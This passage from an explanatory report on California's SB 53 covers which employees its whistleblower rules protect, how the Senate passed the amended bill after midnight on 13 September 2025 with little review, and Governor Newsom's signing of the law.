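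The April text would have counted her as an employee because its definition covered anyone who worked for wages or a salary under a contract of employment, whatever their duties. Only contractors and unpaid advisers had to work on risk to be covered. But the bill would not have protected her, because her report was of 70 deaths and the threshold for critical risk was more than 100.

The enacted law's threshold is 50 deaths, so 70 are enough. But the law protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She does not have that responsibility, so SB 53's own whistleblower rules again do not protect her. A colleague on the risk team who made the same report could be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial.

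The engineer would have done better under the drafts between 17 July and 5 September, when the Assembly had lowered the threshold to 50 but had not yet limited protection to covered employees. In its July letter, the industry coalition had described the protection as already limited to corporate officers and people involved in critical risk. This was wrong about ordinary employees at the time, but the September amendment introduced much the same limit, and covered corporate officers only if they were responsible for risk.

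She may still have a claim under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The enacted text expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report TFAIA violations under that section. If the company's framework said it would not release a model with this capability, and the company released one anyway, it violated the TFAIA. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed this violation. The April bill did not yet include the TFAIA, so the transparency duties added later indirectly gave ordinary employees some protection that the earlier version did not.

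But if the company had followed its framework, told the truth about the risk and broken no other law, she would probably have no violation to report.

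## The Senate's final vote in September and the governor's signature

After the Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to seven on 12 September 2025, the Senate could accept or reject the amendments but could not change them. Rejecting them would have meant negotiating a new version with one day of business left in the year. The 2025–26 session covers two years, so the bill could probably have waited until January. Another senator announced that night that a bill of his own would wait until then. The Senate instead accepted the amendments to SB 53 at about 1:30 a.m. on 13 September, by 29 votes to eight.

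### No second committee review

No Senate policy committee reviewed the transparency duties before this vote. LegiScan's history shows no steps between the Assembly's vote and the Senate's. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists only one Senate document from after May 2025 and before the signing, a floor analysis dated 12 September. Umberg's committee therefore never examined the Assembly's changes to the whistleblower provisions.

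SB 53 also seems to have skipped the Rules Committee, where the Senate's rules normally send a bill that the Assembly has rewritten. Shortly after the vote on SB 53, the presiding officer, Akilah Weber Pierson, sent two other bills to that committee. Another bill, SB 512, almost certainly had a committee vote earlier that week, because Open States' *Vote on SB 512* (2025) lists only five senators voting on 9 September on whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. Umberg was one of the five, though his vote is recorded as "Other", neither yes nor no.

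SB 53 most likely went to its final vote without a committee hearing because the Senate had run out of time. Later that night Tony Strickland, a Republican, asked how the Senate could vote on a budget bill that was not on its daily agenda. According to CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2025), a transcript of the session, Wiener replied that bills often reach the floor without a hearing late in the session, and that "a couple of my bills" that had just passed might have gone to committee if they had arrived earlier. He didn't name them, but SB 53 was one of at least three bills he had presented in the previous hour or so.

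### What the senators had to read

The final text had not changed since 5 September, so senators had a week to read it, but their own staff's analysis is time-stamped 10:23 p.m. on 12 September, about three hours before the vote. A consultant to the Governmental Organization Committee prepared the analysis for the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. It gives the Assembly's vote as 45–7, presumably an interim count.

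The analysis describes the main transparency duties correctly, but much of the material it quotes was out of date. The statement from Wiener's office and the sponsors' letter both said that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, who could also adjust which companies the bill covered. The Assembly had removed both provisions a week earlier, so the analysis names two different agencies as recipients of the incident reports. The only opposing argument was an outdated July letter from the Chamber of Progress.

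The cost estimates had a similar problem. The Attorney General's department expected to need eight staff, at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and said it could not carry out the bill without this money. But its estimate included reviewing incident reports, which would now go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the analysis gave no estimate for that office.

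Staff reused the argument about whistleblowers that Judiciary's staff had made in April. They wrote that the bill protected a "covered employee – as defined", but did not give the definition or mention that the Assembly had narrowed the protection. A senator who remembered the May version could easily have concluded that the whistleblower half of the bill had changed little.

The analysis also left out a provision that bars cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Senators could have learned of this from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of 11 September. That analysis was the better guide to the bill they were about to approve, and it lists 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower.

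In April, Judiciary's staff had listed 16 supporters of the bill, including its three sponsors. By 9 September, the Senate's analysis listed 48, with additions including the California Democratic Party, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California, which might one day host CalCompute. All eight listed opponents were business or trade groups. The analysis left Anthropic off its list of supporters, although the Assembly committee had included it, so senators could not learn from the analysis that a frontier developer backed the bill.

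### The vote after midnight

The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to eight, with three absent. The floor session began on 12 September 2025 and ran until 2:53 a.m. the next day, so records date it differently. CalMatters lists the session under 12 September, while the official history dates the vote to 13 September. LegiScan lists this single vote under both dates. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) covers the two dates together.

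Immediately before the Senate took up SB 53, Umberg presented his own bill, SB 42, on public financing of election campaigns. He ended his short speech with "Urge an aye vote. I'm done." The clerk then started calling the roll on SB 53 before anyone had presented it. Wiener said, "I'm cool just voting," then presented the bill in one long sentence.

He said that the Assembly's amendments came from "discussions with the administration and stakeholders". He described three, which removed the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers, and excluded models trained with less computing power than the bill's threshold. He said that others were valuable for public protection and AI safety.

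This was an odd summary to give the Senate. All three changes relaxed the version the Assembly had written in July, on which senators had never voted. The bill they had passed in May had no audits or revenue threshold. The biggest change from that bill was the addition of the TFAIA, which Wiener did not mention. The staff analysis did, and he probably assumed his colleagues already knew. But anyone relying on the speech alone would have thought the bill had mostly become less strict.

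Nobody else spoke on the bill, including Umberg and its eight opponents. The late hour may have discouraged debate, but senators still spoke on other matters. Two spoke on the next bill, a transport tax for the San Francisco Bay Area. At about 2 a.m. Marie Alvarado-Gil gave a long speech on the cost of home insurance. Roger Niello, the vice-chair of Umberg's committee, questioned how the budget bill had reached the floor when he thought it was still in committee.

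### Who voted which way

Umberg's vote on the final bill is unclear. LegiScan's log, FastDemocracy's list of votes and the CalMatters transcript all give the Senate's totals without names. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reissued its analysis in July 2026 and listed the Assembly members who voted for and against, but still did not show how each senator voted on the amendments. The official history cites page 3039 for the vote, which should be the Senate Journal page that records the roll call.

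Umberg was in the chamber just before the SB 53 vote, when he spoke on SB 42, but senators came and went during the night. After a break that ended at 1:50 a.m., Weber Pierson had to call him back to present a bill, saying, "Senator Umberg, we're waiting for you."

At least five senators who voted aye in May voted no in September. The Senate had passed the bill in May without a single no, and only three senators had no vote recorded, so those three could account for at most three of the eight noes in September. It isn't possible to tell from the totals which senators switched.

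Within a short stretch of the session, the Senate passed four other bills by the same count of 29 to eight: Umberg's campaign bill, the Bay Area tax, a bill on electricity and one on the privacy of transgender people. The repeated count may reflect party membership, but naming the eight senators on that basis would be a guess. If the same eight opposed all five bills, their votes on SB 53 may have had little to do with AI. They were probably not hostile to AI legislation in general, since the Senate also approved SB 11, on AI abuse, by 37 votes to none that night.

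But identical totals can come from different groups of senators, and party doesn't reliably show how a senator voted on this bill. In the Assembly, all seven no votes came from Republicans, but other Republicans, including Dixon and Sanchez, voted aye.

One Assembly member, Macedo, also changed sides. She voted for SB 53 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 1 July, a week before Wiener added the transparency duties. She voted against it in committee on 11 September and on the floor the next day. An objection to the new duties would explain her change and might explain some of the changes in the Senate.

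### The governor's decision

The Senate could not amend the text, so Wiener submitted a letter to the Senate's Daily Journal soon after the vote to clarify his intent regarding "Frontier Developer obligations". He said both parties had cleared it. Such letters were routine, and senators submitted six within a few minutes, including four from Wiener. A court might consult the letter if it found part of the law unclear, but the letter did not change the law's wording.

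The bill reached Newsom on 23 September. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, published after the Legislature's vote, noted that at least part of the technology industry now gave him the "green light". The industry remained divided, with eight groups on the Senate's list of opponents, but a major developer's support made it harder to argue that frontier companies could not accept the bill.

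Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

Wiener's remark about discussions with the administration is probably the best clue in the Senate's proceedings to why the bill avoided a second veto. If Newsom's staff helped negotiate the amendments, the main disagreements were probably settled before the bill reached him. The remark doesn't show which changes they asked for.

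The bill also gave Newsom some of what he had asked for in his 2024 veto message, which the Senate Governmental Organization Committee's staff had quoted at length in March. He had agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but it had to be based on evidence and science. SB 53 drew on a report by experts he had convened, and the incident reports the bill required would give the state more evidence for later decisions.

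SB 53 did much less to answer Newsom's complaint about choosing models by size and cost, since it still selects companies by computing power and revenue. One plausible reason this mattered less in 2025 is that covering a developer needlessly would now burden it less. SB 1047 would have made that developer build safeguards, whereas SB 53 mainly requires documents and reports.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, but does not prescribe any particular test. Some descriptions made the bill sound closer to SB 1047 than it was. Gizmodo wrote that companies would have to submit to new safety tests, and CalMatters reporter Johnson, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, described a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy organisation, gives a better sense of the compromise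 by noting that the 2025 version had lost several testing and safety requirements.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. As of late 2026, the state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027.
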